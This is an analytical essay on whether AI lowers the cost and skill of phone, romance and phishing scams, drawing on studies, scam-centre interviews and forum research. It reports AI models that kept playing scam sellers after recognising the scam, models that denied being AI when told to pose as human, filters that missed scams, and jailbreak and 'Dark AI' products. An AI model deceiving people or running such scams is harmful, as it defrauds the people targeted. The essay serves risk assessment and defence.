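*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) included human voices. The researchers gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked how they would respond. Overall compliance was 16.5%, and listeners rated the best AI voice about as highly as the human ones. Because participants were responding to an imagined situation, the comparison between voices is more reliable than the compliance rate. The researchers concluded that the danger currently comes from cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. By their estimate, phone scams with human callers lose money at US wages, while several AI models could make them profitable.

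US wages are the wrong baseline for a scam centre that hires in a poorer country. Heiding has answered a similar point online by citing the group's earlier work on email, where AI was more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries. That is a good answer for email, but it may not carry over to phone calls, which need minutes of voice computing, while the text of an email costs a fraction of a cent to generate. The wider literature doesn't settle the question either. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes earlier work on automated scam callers as mainly measuring attack success, evasion of safeguards and cost, and a researcher can measure all of these without observing a human scammer.

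### From a cheap task to more abuse

Six premises must hold before a demonstration that an agent does a task cheaply implies that attackers' costs fall and abuse therefore rises. Each premise can fail, but people often make this inference quickly.

1. The agent does the whole task. A test may cover only the easy part, as when the researchers themselves play willing victims.
2. It does so cheaply. The price may leave out failures, supervision or accounts.
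3. It costs less than what attackers use now. A rented kit, a low-paid worker or a script may already be cheaper.
4. Attackers can get similar results. They may lack the researchers' skill, lose their accounts, or distrust a tool that makes mistakes with their money.
5. The cheaper task made up a large part of the total cost. Otherwise the saving is small.
6. Attackers respond by reaching more victims. They may be unable to launder more money, or may find that rival scammers are calling the same people.

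If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 26% of the time. In practice they aren't independent, because a criminal who has found a cheap way to make calls has a strong incentive to solve the laundering problem too. The premises can also hold for one attacker and fail for another, so a demonstrated capability that doesn't help an established call centre may still help someone who could never have staffed one.

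### Why demonstrations can understate uplift

A weak result can also mislead. If the 2024 agent had made no mistakes and its runs had cost the same, the cost per success would have fallen from $12.55 to $2.51 for the bank transfer, and to between 12 and 28 cents for the other four scams. The pooled figure includes every scam tested, whereas a criminal could have saved money immediately by dropping the bank transfer. The other 20 runs cost about 48 cents per success, roughly a quarter of the pooled figure.

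Scammers can also refine their methods by trying hundreds of versions on real targets, whereas researchers are limited by their budget and an ethics board. Criminals can split the work too, for instance by having an agent open the conversation and a person take over with promising victims. A test that compares a fully automated agent with a fully human caller misses that combination, which could work better than either.

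Comparing each new model only with the latest tools can hide a large total change. If each of ten successive models cuts an attacker's cost by 10%, each improvement looks small, but together they cut the cost by 65%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) avoids this problem by always using attackers with little or no AI as its baseline. Its uplift figures still depend on expert judgement, because experts convert evidence such as benchmark scores into estimates of risk. The previous model is the right baseline for a decision about one new model, but the attacker's method before AI is the right one for judging whether AI as a whole has made abuse cheaper.

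Open-weight models are also harder to assess because users can keep modifying them after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison on release day therefore can't settle how much harm the model might eventually enable, and proposes agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a new comparison.

### Questions to ask about a claimed saving

- Which attacker would save money, and what does that attacker use now?
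- Did success mean a completed step, a disclosed secret or money the attacker could keep?
- Who were the victims, and did they have anything to lose?
- Does the cost include failed attempts and people who never answered?
- Does it include accounts, supervision and cash-out?
- How much of the scheme's total cost does the saving affect?
- How many attempts is the success rate from?
- How old is the model, and could an attacker have improved on the method?

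## Labour cost: fraud by conversation and by personalised message

Romance-baiting scams take a lot of typing. A scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks, then persuades that person to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. News reports often call this "pig butchering", a name that many researchers avoid because it demeans the victims. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) explains that criminals put in so much work because a personal connection lets them take more money from one person.

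### Three stages and the people who work on them

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gilad Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages called Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers write to strangers in bulk, often pretending to have texted a wrong number. They ask about each person's job, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor, doubtful or slow to reply. The Line is weeks or months of daily messages from a wealthy, attractive persona who gradually brings up investing. In the Sinker, senior staff take over, bring the victim to a fake investment site, show invented gains, press for larger sums and finally charge fees for withdrawals that never arrive. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

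The screening in the Hook is better evidence that scammers filter their targets than Herley's catalogue of Nigerian emails is. One trafficked worker described collecting these details so the team could decide whether to continue with a person. But this filtering happens after contact and requires labour.

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 were higher up, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers reconstructed the structure of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using survivors' floorplans and staffing data that its personnel department confirmed. In that division, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line, and the other 13% handled the Sinker, management, laundering and technical systems.

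That figure comes from one division, and charities and survivor networks introduced many of the interviewees, so the evidence mainly covers large compounds. Amerhauser and Goodwin also describe scam centres in flats, villas and prisons, where the split could be quite different.

### What scam-centre labour costs

Whether an agent saves money depends on the cost of the worker it replaces, and reports of pay are scattered. Haizan (2026), in *Gaji RM3,000, Siap Ada KPI*, reports that workers at a scam centre raided by Malaysian immigration officers earned 3,000 ringgit a month (roughly $750), minus deductions for missed targets. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Laos* describes a man who was lured to a compound there and received the $1,200 salary he had been promised, in a zone where some people worked up to 17 hours a day.

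Assuming 12-hour days and 26 working days a month, those salaries come to between $2.40 and $3.85 an hour. The calculations below use $3.

Wages are only part of the cost. The Malaysian resort cost 30,000 ringgit a month to rent, as much as ten workers' pay, and the operation also had a generator, satellite internet and lookouts. Captors may pay forced labourers little or nothing, but they have to acquire, house and guard them. ProPublica interviewed a man whose captors sold him twice and whose ransom rose from $7,000 to $15,500. The ransom doesn't show what his buyers paid, but if a centre paid $7,000 for a worker and held that person for a year, the purchase would add $583 a month.

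One worker can also target many people. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, follows Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a centre in Myanmar. He chatted with more than 100 people at once and targeted about 50,000 in a month, according to records he smuggled out. Over 312 working hours, that is 22 seconds per target, or about 2 cents at $3 an hour. He used software built with AI models, so the figure already includes some help from AI. Most of those contacts cannot have become long relationships. At the same wage, giving one target 15 minutes a day for a week takes 105 minutes and costs $5.25.

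### A share of staff is not a share of cost

Gressel and colleagues argue that the work of the 87% is easy to automate because it is repetitive, scripted and text-based. But the 87% is a share of staff, not of costs, and front-line workers cost the least per person. In a division of 300, they number 261. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the other 39 cost $4,000 a month each, or $156,000 in total, and that rent, protection, accounts and everything else cost $200,000 a month. The table shows how the possible saving depends on the cost of a front-line worker.

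| Monthly cost of a front-line worker | Front-line share of total cost | Total saving if agents cut front-line cost by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 18% | 16% |
| $1,000 | 42% | 38% |
| $2,000 | 59% | 54% |

The last column shows the saving, s·r. Centres that exploit their workers most have the least to gain from cutting the wage bill. All of these savings are far below 87%.

The table probably leaves out part of the saving, because a centre with fewer workers also needs fewer beds, guards and supervisors, which would cut some of the $200,000. Gressel and colleagues add that spreading the work across computers would leave less for police to raid. That benefit could matter more to a syndicate than wages, but it is hard to put a dollar figure on. As of June 2026, syndicates were still investing in buildings. The Associated Press found at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown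 the previous autumn.

### How far the centres already used language models

Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They pasted in rough drafts to improve the tone, translated messages, and had the model draft replies from the chat so far. Fewer than 35% described pilots of further automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a model running the whole Line stage, and insiders in all 145 interviews stressed that senior specialists handled the Sinker.

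The insiders' main explanation was cost. Trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for model use.

These interviews are good evidence that scammers use AI, but weaker evidence of how much it helps them. The clearest gain is probably in languages. Koorimannil speaks Malayalam, and his targets lived in at least 17 countries, so he could hardly have written to most of them without machine translation. The gain is smaller when compared with older translation programs, which a centre could have used instead, and nobody appears to have measured it. The Associated Press reports that scammers who bought AI-based software for this work took in tens of millions of dollars, but they might have earned much of that without it.

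Anthropic has described more than 4,700 AI personas that interacted with 25,000 people, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*.

### Seven days with a human and an AI

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could do the work of the Line. They enrolled 32 people, mostly from a university community, and 22 finished. For seven days, each of the 22 texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day per partner, believing both were human. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The agent summarised each day's chat for later use and could restart a conversation that had gone quiet.

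On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. About ten people (46%) complied with the agent and about four (18%) with the human. Participants also reported trusting the agent more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

Gressel and colleagues say the 46% doesn't predict financial loss, but the press overstated the result. Gaetano (2026), in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, called the app "sketchy" and reported the result as a comparison of scammers.

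The gap is also uncertain. Because every participant dealt with both partners, its statistical strength depends on how many people complied with both requests, which can't be worked out from the two percentages. If all four who said yes to the human also said yes to the agent, equally persuasive partners would produce a gap at least this wide about 3% of the time. If none of them did, the figure is about 18%. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game from the human and a productivity tool from the agent, so some people may have said yes to one partner because they preferred that app.

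The university employees who acted as human partners were an imperfect stand-in for scam-centre workers. They lacked the months of practice that real scammers have and did not face threats if they failed. But they presumably had far fewer chats to manage than real scammers, who divide their attention among dozens of people. Participants praised the agent for listening and for taking an interest in everything they said. A person can do that too, but only by spending more time on each target, which raises the centre's labour cost per target.

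### The cost of an automated romance scam

*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) compared the cost of AI agents with that of human labour in scam centres. The researchers built a synthetic online environment, which EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes as linked dating, social-networking and webmail services. Its user profiles were artificial and programmed to comply. The researchers gave 19 models ten runs each, and a run succeeded if the agent emailed its target a request for a bank transfer with payment details.

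Only 21 of the 190 runs succeeded, all with open-weight models. Closed frontier models, the most capable commercial systems, generally stopped earlier, and very small models couldn't complete the scam. Moderately sized open-weight models could, and Francis and colleagues estimate that these models cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour.

A successful run with an open-weight model cost about 20 cents in model use, and the average run cost about 30 cents. All 190 runs, including failures, cost about $57, or $2.71 per success. As with the voice agents in the previous section, this average includes models that a criminal would quickly drop. A model that succeeded in seven runs out of ten, at 20 cents a run, would cost 29 cents per success. With only ten runs per model, though, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

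The 90% saving depends on how much of a worker's time the agent replaces. The agent costs 30 cents, which buys six minutes of work at $3 an hour, so it is at least 90% cheaper only if a person would need an hour or more for the same job. The next table is based on the 105-minute courtship above and the assumption that a worker can handle several chats at once with no loss of quality.

| Chats a worker handles at once | Labour cost per target | Saving from an agent at 30 cents |
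|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.25 | 94% |
| 3 | $1.75 | 83% |
| 10 | $0.53 | 43% |
| 20 | $0.26 | None: the agent costs 14% more |

So a saving of more than 90% is plausible compared with a worker who gives each target full attention. It is doubtful compared with someone like Koorimannil, who had more than 100 chats open, although the quality of his attention must have suffered. This may partly explain why insiders considered trafficked labour cheaper.

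The agent's cost also depends on the length of the conversation. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and a chat model normally rereads the earlier conversation before each reply. If every message is 50 tokens long, the model reads about 50 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n replies. Thirty replies require about 23,000 tokens and 300 replies about 2.3 million, so ten times as many replies mean nearly 100 times as much reading. At an invented price of 10 cents per million tokens, the reading would cost 0.2 cents for the short conversation and 23 cents for the long one.

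Software can reduce this growth by limiting what the agent rereads. The agent in the seven-day study reread only its daily summaries, the last 20 messages and whatever had arrived since the morning. If that came to 2,000 tokens per reply, the rereading for 300 replies would cost 6 cents. A few weeks of courtship would therefore cost more than a short test run, but the agent would probably still be cheaper than a human worker handling only a few chats.

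Tests on programmed profiles can show whether an agent is able to complete the steps and what they cost, but not whether a real person would answer the first message, keep writing for a month or send the money. According to EconoTimes, the paper lists longer conversations, less compliant targets, account bans and teams of humans and AI as possible next tests. If one real person in 100 paid after receiving the agent's request (an invented rate), each payment would cost $29 in model use instead of 29 cents, not counting the cost of conversations that ended before the request.

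Even $29 is tiny next to what a romance-baiting victim loses. If a victim brings in $20,000, a human scammer who costs $5.25 per target breaks even when about one target in 3,800 pays. With labour that cheap, the number of people a centre can approach is probably limited by how many workers it can recruit, house and control, rather than by wages. An agent would relax that limit whether or not it was cheaper.

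Labour costs matter far more in scams that pay little. To break even on the $70 delivery fee in Squire's marketplace test, a seller who spent 105 minutes, or $5.25 of labour, on each buyer would need 7.5% of them to pay, while an agent costing 30 cents per buyer would need 0.43%. In practice nobody spends that long on a $70 scam. The buyer in Squire's test typically paid by the third turn, which would take a person only a few minutes.

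### Why some tests find refusals and others find none

Francis and colleagues concluded that the safety features of frontier models withstand romance scams, while Gressel and colleagues found that existing safeguards failed to detect these scams. Both findings can be true because they concern different safeguards and different parts of the scam.

Unlike a refusal, which comes from the model itself, a filter is a separate program that reads messages and flags suspicious ones. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters on 250 artificial dialogues, each covering seven days of the Hook and Line. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 18.8% of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2% and Google's Perspective flagged 1.6%. None of the filters identified a dialogue as a scam. Every flag was a false alarm, such as a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness being flagged as harassment.

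Llama Guard did much better on cruder fraud, flagging 97.6% of tax scams and 75.6% of online shopping scams. The other two filters flagged none of either, since they mainly look for abusive language. A romance scam contains little that any of these filters can detect until the scammer asks for money, and the test dialogues ended before that point.

The models' own rules didn't help in that setting either. Gressel and colleagues instructed three commercial models to pose as human, then asked them a total of 300 times whether they were AI. No response disclosed that they were.

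In *Cheap Date?*, by contrast, a single agent had to run the scam through to a request for a bank transfer, which makes its purpose much easier to recognise. The tests also used no jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), so they show how frontier models respond to a plain request. In the centres, people ask for the money themselves and use models for translation and polite conversation, which gives a provider very little reason to refuse.

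Squire's test falls between the two, because the model itself asked for the money but its instructions never used the word "scam". Some closed models complied. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro got paid in 90 of 120 conversations and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 78. Buyers paid 48% of the time when the seller's reasoning showed that it had recognised a scam but it kept playing the role, and 85% of the time when its reasoning showed no such recognition. In several cases, a model's reasoning described it as an honest seller, and it took the money.

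Squire also found that counting refusals alone is misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 refused outright in only three conversations but settled for payment on delivery in 88.

When a model refuses, the attacker loses the difference between that model and the best one that complies. The cheapest models that complied in Squire's test were open-weight, so on a simple script the difference is close to nothing. It may be larger in a month-long courtship. Several of the models that complied are Chinese, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that centres had strict orders to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. A centre that ran one on its own computers would not send its chats to an outside provider, but it would need the equipment and someone who could maintain it.

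### Personalised phishing

Phishing takes much less labour per target than conversational fraud, because the attacker writes only one message. Spear phishing takes more labour than generic phishing, because the attacker first researches the target and then tailors the message. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found similar click rates whether experts or AI did the research and writing.

The next table converts the click rates from their experiment into a cost per click. It assumes that an expert spends 30 minutes on each target and a person checking the AI's work spends three minutes, both at $20 an hour. It uses 0.4 cents an email for the AI's own cost, the upper figure in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, and about $80 per million messages for generic mail, from the Storm study.

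| Method | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | $10.00 | 54% | $18.52 |
| AI with a human check | $1.00 | 56% | $1.79 |
| Fully automated AI | 0.4 cents | 54% | 0.74 cents |
| Generic mass mail | 0.008 cents | 12% | 0.07 cents |

The human check makes each click more than 200 times as expensive and raises the click rate by two percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An attacker who wanted clicks would probably skip the check and accept some bad emails.

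At $3 an hour, a person would have to research the target and write the email in under five seconds to match the AI's cost of 0.4 cents. This supports Heiding's claim that AI writes scam emails for less than even low-paid scammers do.

Before delivery costs, generic mail is still ten times cheaper per click than automated personalised mail. With these click rates, personalised mail becomes cheaper once delivery costs more than about a tenth of a cent per message. If each delivered message needs 2 cents of addresses, accounts and sending capacity (an invented figure), a click costs 16.7 cents by generic mail and 4.4 cents by personalised mail. Better filters and quicker account bans make both kinds more expensive, but they also push attackers towards personalised messages by raising the cost of delivery.

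The click rates are the weakest part of this calculation. In the experiment, even generic emails got a click from about one recipient in eight, while Storm's pharmacy mail got one visit per 7,900 messages that mail servers accepted. The content and filtering differed, but the gap is too wide to apply the 12% or 54% rate to real campaigns. The ratio between the two rates is more useful. If every method got one-hundredth as many clicks in practice, each click would cost 100 times more and the ranking would stay the same.

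That ratio is uncertain too, because the groups were so small. Personalisation very probably helped, but the advantage of automated over generic emails could be anywhere from about 19 to 65 percentage points.

### How quickly the prices go out of date

Estimates of model cost quickly go out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every three months. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

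The 13-fold annual fall in price may explain why insiders and *Cheap Date?* disagree about cost. At that rate, a run that cost 30 cents in December 2026 would have cost about $3.90 a year earlier and about $50 in December 2024, when Gressel and colleagues had just begun asking about AI. Trafficked labour could easily have been cheaper than AI then and more expensive now.

This argument is rough. Answering science questions and sustaining a romance scam take different abilities, and the open-weight models of 2024 might not have been able to sustain one at any price. Attackers may also spend the savings on better models or longer conversations, in which case their bills would fall more slowly than prices.

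Wages in scam centres have no comparable trend, so agents become cheaper relative to workers over time. If agents are estimated to cost half as much as labour, then a year later, at this rate, they would cost about 4% as much.

The benefit to the attacker also shrinks, because a cheaper model can save at most what the model cost. If an agent's conversations each cost 30 cents in model use and $1 in accounts and phone numbers (the $1 is invented), a 13-fold fall in the model's price cuts the total from $1.30 to about $1.02, a saving of 21%. The next 13-fold fall saves about 2 cents.

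## Skill requirements: whether agents let unskilled people in

Cheaper conversations help people who already know how to run a scam. Whether agents also bring in people who don't is a separate question, and the common claim that AI "lowers the barrier" to crime combines three effects. AI may lower the skill requirement, the least competence a person needs to reach a given success rate with the tools and services on sale. It may let skilled people do more. Beginners may also get results by paying for other people's skill, which cybercrime-as-a-service made possible long before AI agents.

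### Three meanings of a lower barrier

The table uses invented figures to show all three effects in one scheme.

| Method | Beginner's success rate | Skilled person's success rate | Skilled person's attempts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own tools, no AI | 0% | 2% | 1,000 |
| Rented kit | 1% | 2% | 2,000 |
| AI agent | 1.1% | 2% | 5,000 |

The rented kit already lets a beginner in, and the agent raises the beginner's rate only from 1% to 1.1%. A skilled person gains much more from the agent, going from 40 successes a month to 100. Comparing a beginner who has an agent with a beginner who has nothing would credit AI with the whole 1.1%, although the kit alone gives 1%. An agent that cost less than the kit could still bring in beginners, but by lowering the price rather than the skill required.

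Two schemes against Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese phone company, show how hard it is to separate these effects. In February 2025, police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16. According to The Japan Times (2025), they had a program, made with help from ChatGPT, that logged in to the company's system with IDs and passwords bought on Telegram and signed up for phone lines. The boys made about $50,270 from more than 1,000 lines, or at most about $50 a line, according to Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT*.

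ChatGPT seems to have lowered the skill requirement here, but the boys' youth doesn't prove they lacked skill, and Automaton describes ChatGPT as a way to "improve efficiency". If a freelance programmer would have charged $1,000 for the same program (an invented price), ChatGPT saved the boys about 2% of what they took. They would still have needed the stolen logins and buyers for the lines without ChatGPT.

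Particle.news' *Tokyo Police Arrest Teen Site Operator and Student* describes the other scheme, in which a 19-year-old ran a website that obtained Rakuten lines for paying customers, including a 20-year-old student. Police estimate that fraudsters took out roughly 1,000 lines in 2024. The student did not need a program, whether written with ChatGPT or not. The comparison is rough because the site's operator may also have used AI, but it suggests that a beginner could already get a similar result by paying for the service.

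The clearest case of AI raising skilled people's output is the dating-app network with more than 4,700 AI personas. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) identifies its operator as a Chinese app studio, which used the Claude model to build more than 20 apps and to write as the personas. In two weeks the personas handled about 2.36 million messages. If a person took 20 seconds over each message (an invented figure), the work would have taken about 78 people working 12-hour days. The studio still hired real people for live video calls, which Claude couldn't make. An app studio could presumably have launched one fraudulent app without AI, so the gain was in volume.

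### What people on the forums say

Hughes and colleagues looked for these effects in CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025 for words related to AI and found 97,895 threads. Two researchers closely read 3,203 of them: 300 drawn at random across forums and dates, 300 drawn across the topics that a statistical model had found, and 2,603 that a language model had classed as likely to be about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary words and accepting the code with little checking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

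The threads that the language model chose were longer and more relevant, but on their own they would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because they overrepresented vibe coding and missed uses of AI that were more common. The model also labelled 106 threads as accounts of someone overcoming a barrier, but its detailed labels were almost always wrong, so that number can't serve as a count of successful beginners.

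In the forum threads, beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating there. Users explained that someone who doesn't understand a program can't tell which part has broken, and so can't ask the model to fix it. Experienced programmers saved time, mainly on tasks they used to do by searching the web for error messages or copying from reference sheets. Much of this work was for their day jobs or hobbies. The researchers found no credible account of a language model discovering a new security flaw or meaningfully improving malicious code.

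The gains were clearest where people were already producing large volumes of material for small returns:

- **Search spam.** Operators fill websites with text in order to rank on Google and earn advertising money. Their income was falling, partly because Google had begun to answer questions with AI summaries, and they used language models to produce more pages to make up for it.
- **Social media bots.** AI made automated accounts look less repetitive, which makes them harder to detect, though running them still took a lot of manual work.
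- **Some romance scams.** A few users described cloned voices and altered images that made their personas more believable. Others complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead, and that customers had grown suspicious.

Even here, earnings were often modest. Selling AI-written e-books, a common scheme, typically brought in a few hundred dollars a week and still required editing by hand. Hughes and colleagues argue that programming never held most of these businesses back, and they found almost no discussion of agents doing the administrative work that did.

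Safeguards on the main commercial models appear to have made misuse harder, especially for beginners. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Known jailbreaks still worked on older open-weight models, but those models were slower, less capable and demanding to run. Determined offenders could get around these obstacles, but beginners had less patience. Hughes and colleagues think the added difficulty helped stop abuse from growing.

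### Stand-Alone Complex and Vibercrime

The two scenarios in the study's title differ most in what they imply about skill. In the extreme case, the "Stand-Alone Complex", each gang is one person. Routine administrative work would then need even less skill than it does now, while people who were good at directing AI systems would become valuable. Conflict would probably grow, because many one-person gangs would compete for the same hijacked computers, servers and customers.

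In the modest case, "vibercrime", skilled programmers become somewhat more productive but lose part of the gain to checking the code. More beginners enter, but they sell poor products that they can't maintain.

In a peer-reviewed paper, Hughes and colleagues found traces of both in 2025, but concluded that even "Vibercrime" might overstate the change so far. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* includes "don't panic yet" among the team's messages to industry.

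A later study of the dark-web forum Dread also found little sign of people carrying out whole frauds alone. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) sorted nine fraud-related communities into six stages, from acquiring tools to laundering money, using data from February 2018 to January 2026. Only 89 of 50,761 accounts took part in all three later stages (forging identities, using them against banks, and cashing out) and at least one earlier stage. AI terms appeared in 1,102 of about 373,000 posts and comments, with 682 in the hacking community and only eight in total in the communities for attacking banks and laundering money. A keyword count misses people who use AI without mentioning it, but it suggests that interest in AI was concentrated on making tools rather than on stealing or laundering money.

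### A smaller study that includes closed forums

In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) covered 21 forums from January to July 2025, including some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They worked with Flare, a company that sells monitoring of such forums and employs one of the three researchers. Flare's search tool returned 12,707 threads. The researchers kept 163 of them, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors.

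The researchers rated the technical level of each thread. About 40% showed no knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use, 28% showed an understanding of what the tools could and couldn't do, and 32% showed mastery. Each rating covers a whole thread, which may include both beginners and experts. The ratings probably understate the share of beginners, because the researchers excluded threads about sexual images, which came mainly from low-level forums. An AI tool also made the initial selection, which can distort a sample considerably, as Hughes and colleagues found.

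Contributors to the conversations disagreed. One thought AI gave beginners the "false impression" that they could write whatever they wanted, while another said that it "democratises crime". Several suspected that the critics were protecting their own jobs. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use was still experimental and driven by curiosity, and that AI looked more promising for scams than for malware.

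Some offenders were paying for help with the AI itself. One offered $120 an hour to anyone who could recommend models that would answer illegal questions and help set them up. An hour at that rate costs more than a week's subscription to the Outsider phishing kit, which is $88. A person who has to hire an expert to get an unrestricted model running still depends on skilled help, and may do better to rent the kit.

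### "Dark AI" products

Sellers of "Dark AI" chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT promise to remove that difficulty, advertising the products as free of safeguards or specially trained for crime. If the chatbots worked as advertised, they would be the most direct way for AI to let beginners commit these crimes.

Forum users mostly found these products disappointing. Hughes and colleagues saw many requests for free access and a lot of speculation, but no significant evidence of a beginner learning from one or using one to build a working tool. People who said they had developed one of the products called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Hughes and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues, who examined 212 such services and found only eight systems behind them.

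Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products across 50 threads, but 21 came up only once or twice. Experienced users dismissed many as scams or repackaged jailbreaks, and some feared that a seller could watch their conversations or take their stolen data. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes many such products as "wrappers" that resell access to a mainstream model. A wrapper can still help someone who can't write a jailbreak, but it can do no more than the underlying model, and the model's provider can close the accounts the wrapper uses.

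Counts of how often people mention these products give a different impression. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%* reports that the security firm KELA found a 219% rise in mentions of malicious AI tools and tactics during 2024. Hughes and colleagues, however, saw discussion of Dark AI decline from early 2024. The two studies used different forums and search terms, and a mention may be an advertisement, a complaint or a link to a news story. KELA sells information about criminal threats, so it benefits when threats look large. Sophos, which sells security software, has the same incentive, but its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* found only a slight shift in attitudes a year after its first study, with many forum users still sceptical.

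### Evidence that unskilled people are getting in

AI developers can see offenders' requests to their models, which forum researchers can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to make ransomware and sold it to others for $400 to $1,200. The company judged that this person appeared to depend on AI to produce working malware. Targeted ransomware is outside commodity abuse, but this remains the most direct published example of AI supplying a skill that an offender lacked. The buyers, however, were paying someone else for the skill, as buyers of such kits did before AI.

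Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* concluded from the case that the barrier to developing ransomware had "disappeared". One ransomware seller is too little evidence for so general a claim, and Forrester sells advice to heads of corporate security.

Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that Tokyo police obtained a warrant in December 2025 for a 17-year-old accused of taking about 7.25 million membership records from a Japanese internet cafe chain, using a program he had created with ChatGPT. Police had not confirmed any misuse of the records. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports a second arrest in July 2026. How well either suspect could program without help is unclear.

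The largest set of cases comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a score out of 100 that combined the threat the person posed, how much the model could contribute and the likely impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. More people with low or moderate skill were using Claude during live break-ins as well as to prepare for them.

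Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the other components (0.28 squared). If dangerous activity still required expertise, the correlation would probably be stronger.

By September 2026, Anthropic said that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include thieves who gave agents general goals and often did not understand the systems they stole from. A lone French-speaking activist used agents against political parties and media organisations and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform.

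These reports deserve weight because they describe observed activity in detail, and because it is awkward for a company to publish how criminals used its product. But Anthropic sells the models whose abilities it describes, and it benefits from showing that it catches offenders. It also says its 2026 cases are the most notable ones, not typical ones.

Guru and colleagues chose 832 accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably left out beginners who tried something once and gave up. Claude itself graded each person's skill based on the prompts and tools they used. The study had no comparison group without AI, and better detection may account for some of the rise in risk. The growth was concentrated in work inside victims' networks, while phishing became less common from the first half to the second. So the figures are better evidence about intrusions than about toll texts or marketplace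 scams.

### Testing the forum evidence

Timing could explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. The CrimeBB threads stop on 10 December 2025, just as the period covered by Anthropic's newest cases begins, and agents that completed longer tasks in 2026 may have helped people whom the tools of 2025 didn't. However, most of the 832 banned accounts date from the same months as the forum study's last year. In that group, 80% misused Claude Code, a tool in which the model works as an agent, while Hughes and colleagues found very little use of agents on the forums. Either such users were a small minority of offenders, or they weren't discussing their use of agents on the forums.

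Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their study also misses organised scam groups. The forums they studied are open to anyone, whereas scam centres recruit through false job offers and traffickers and have little reason to post. The scam-centre insiders who told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT daily were mostly translating and polishing messages. This reduces the language skill scammers need, even allowing for older translation software, but a study that looks for beginners learning to program would miss it.

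Successful users may also keep quiet to protect a profitable method or avoid the police. Hughes and colleagues give several reasons to expect evidence on the forums anyway. People who could prove they had a repeatable method would win status there, and sellers would use it to advertise. Successful techniques in the past produced a trade in tools, guides and services, and Hughes and colleagues would expect to see one for AI by now. People talked a lot about AI where it did change the business, as in search spam. Even if much of the conversation has moved to Telegram or Discord, a major change should still show up on forums that remain large and active.

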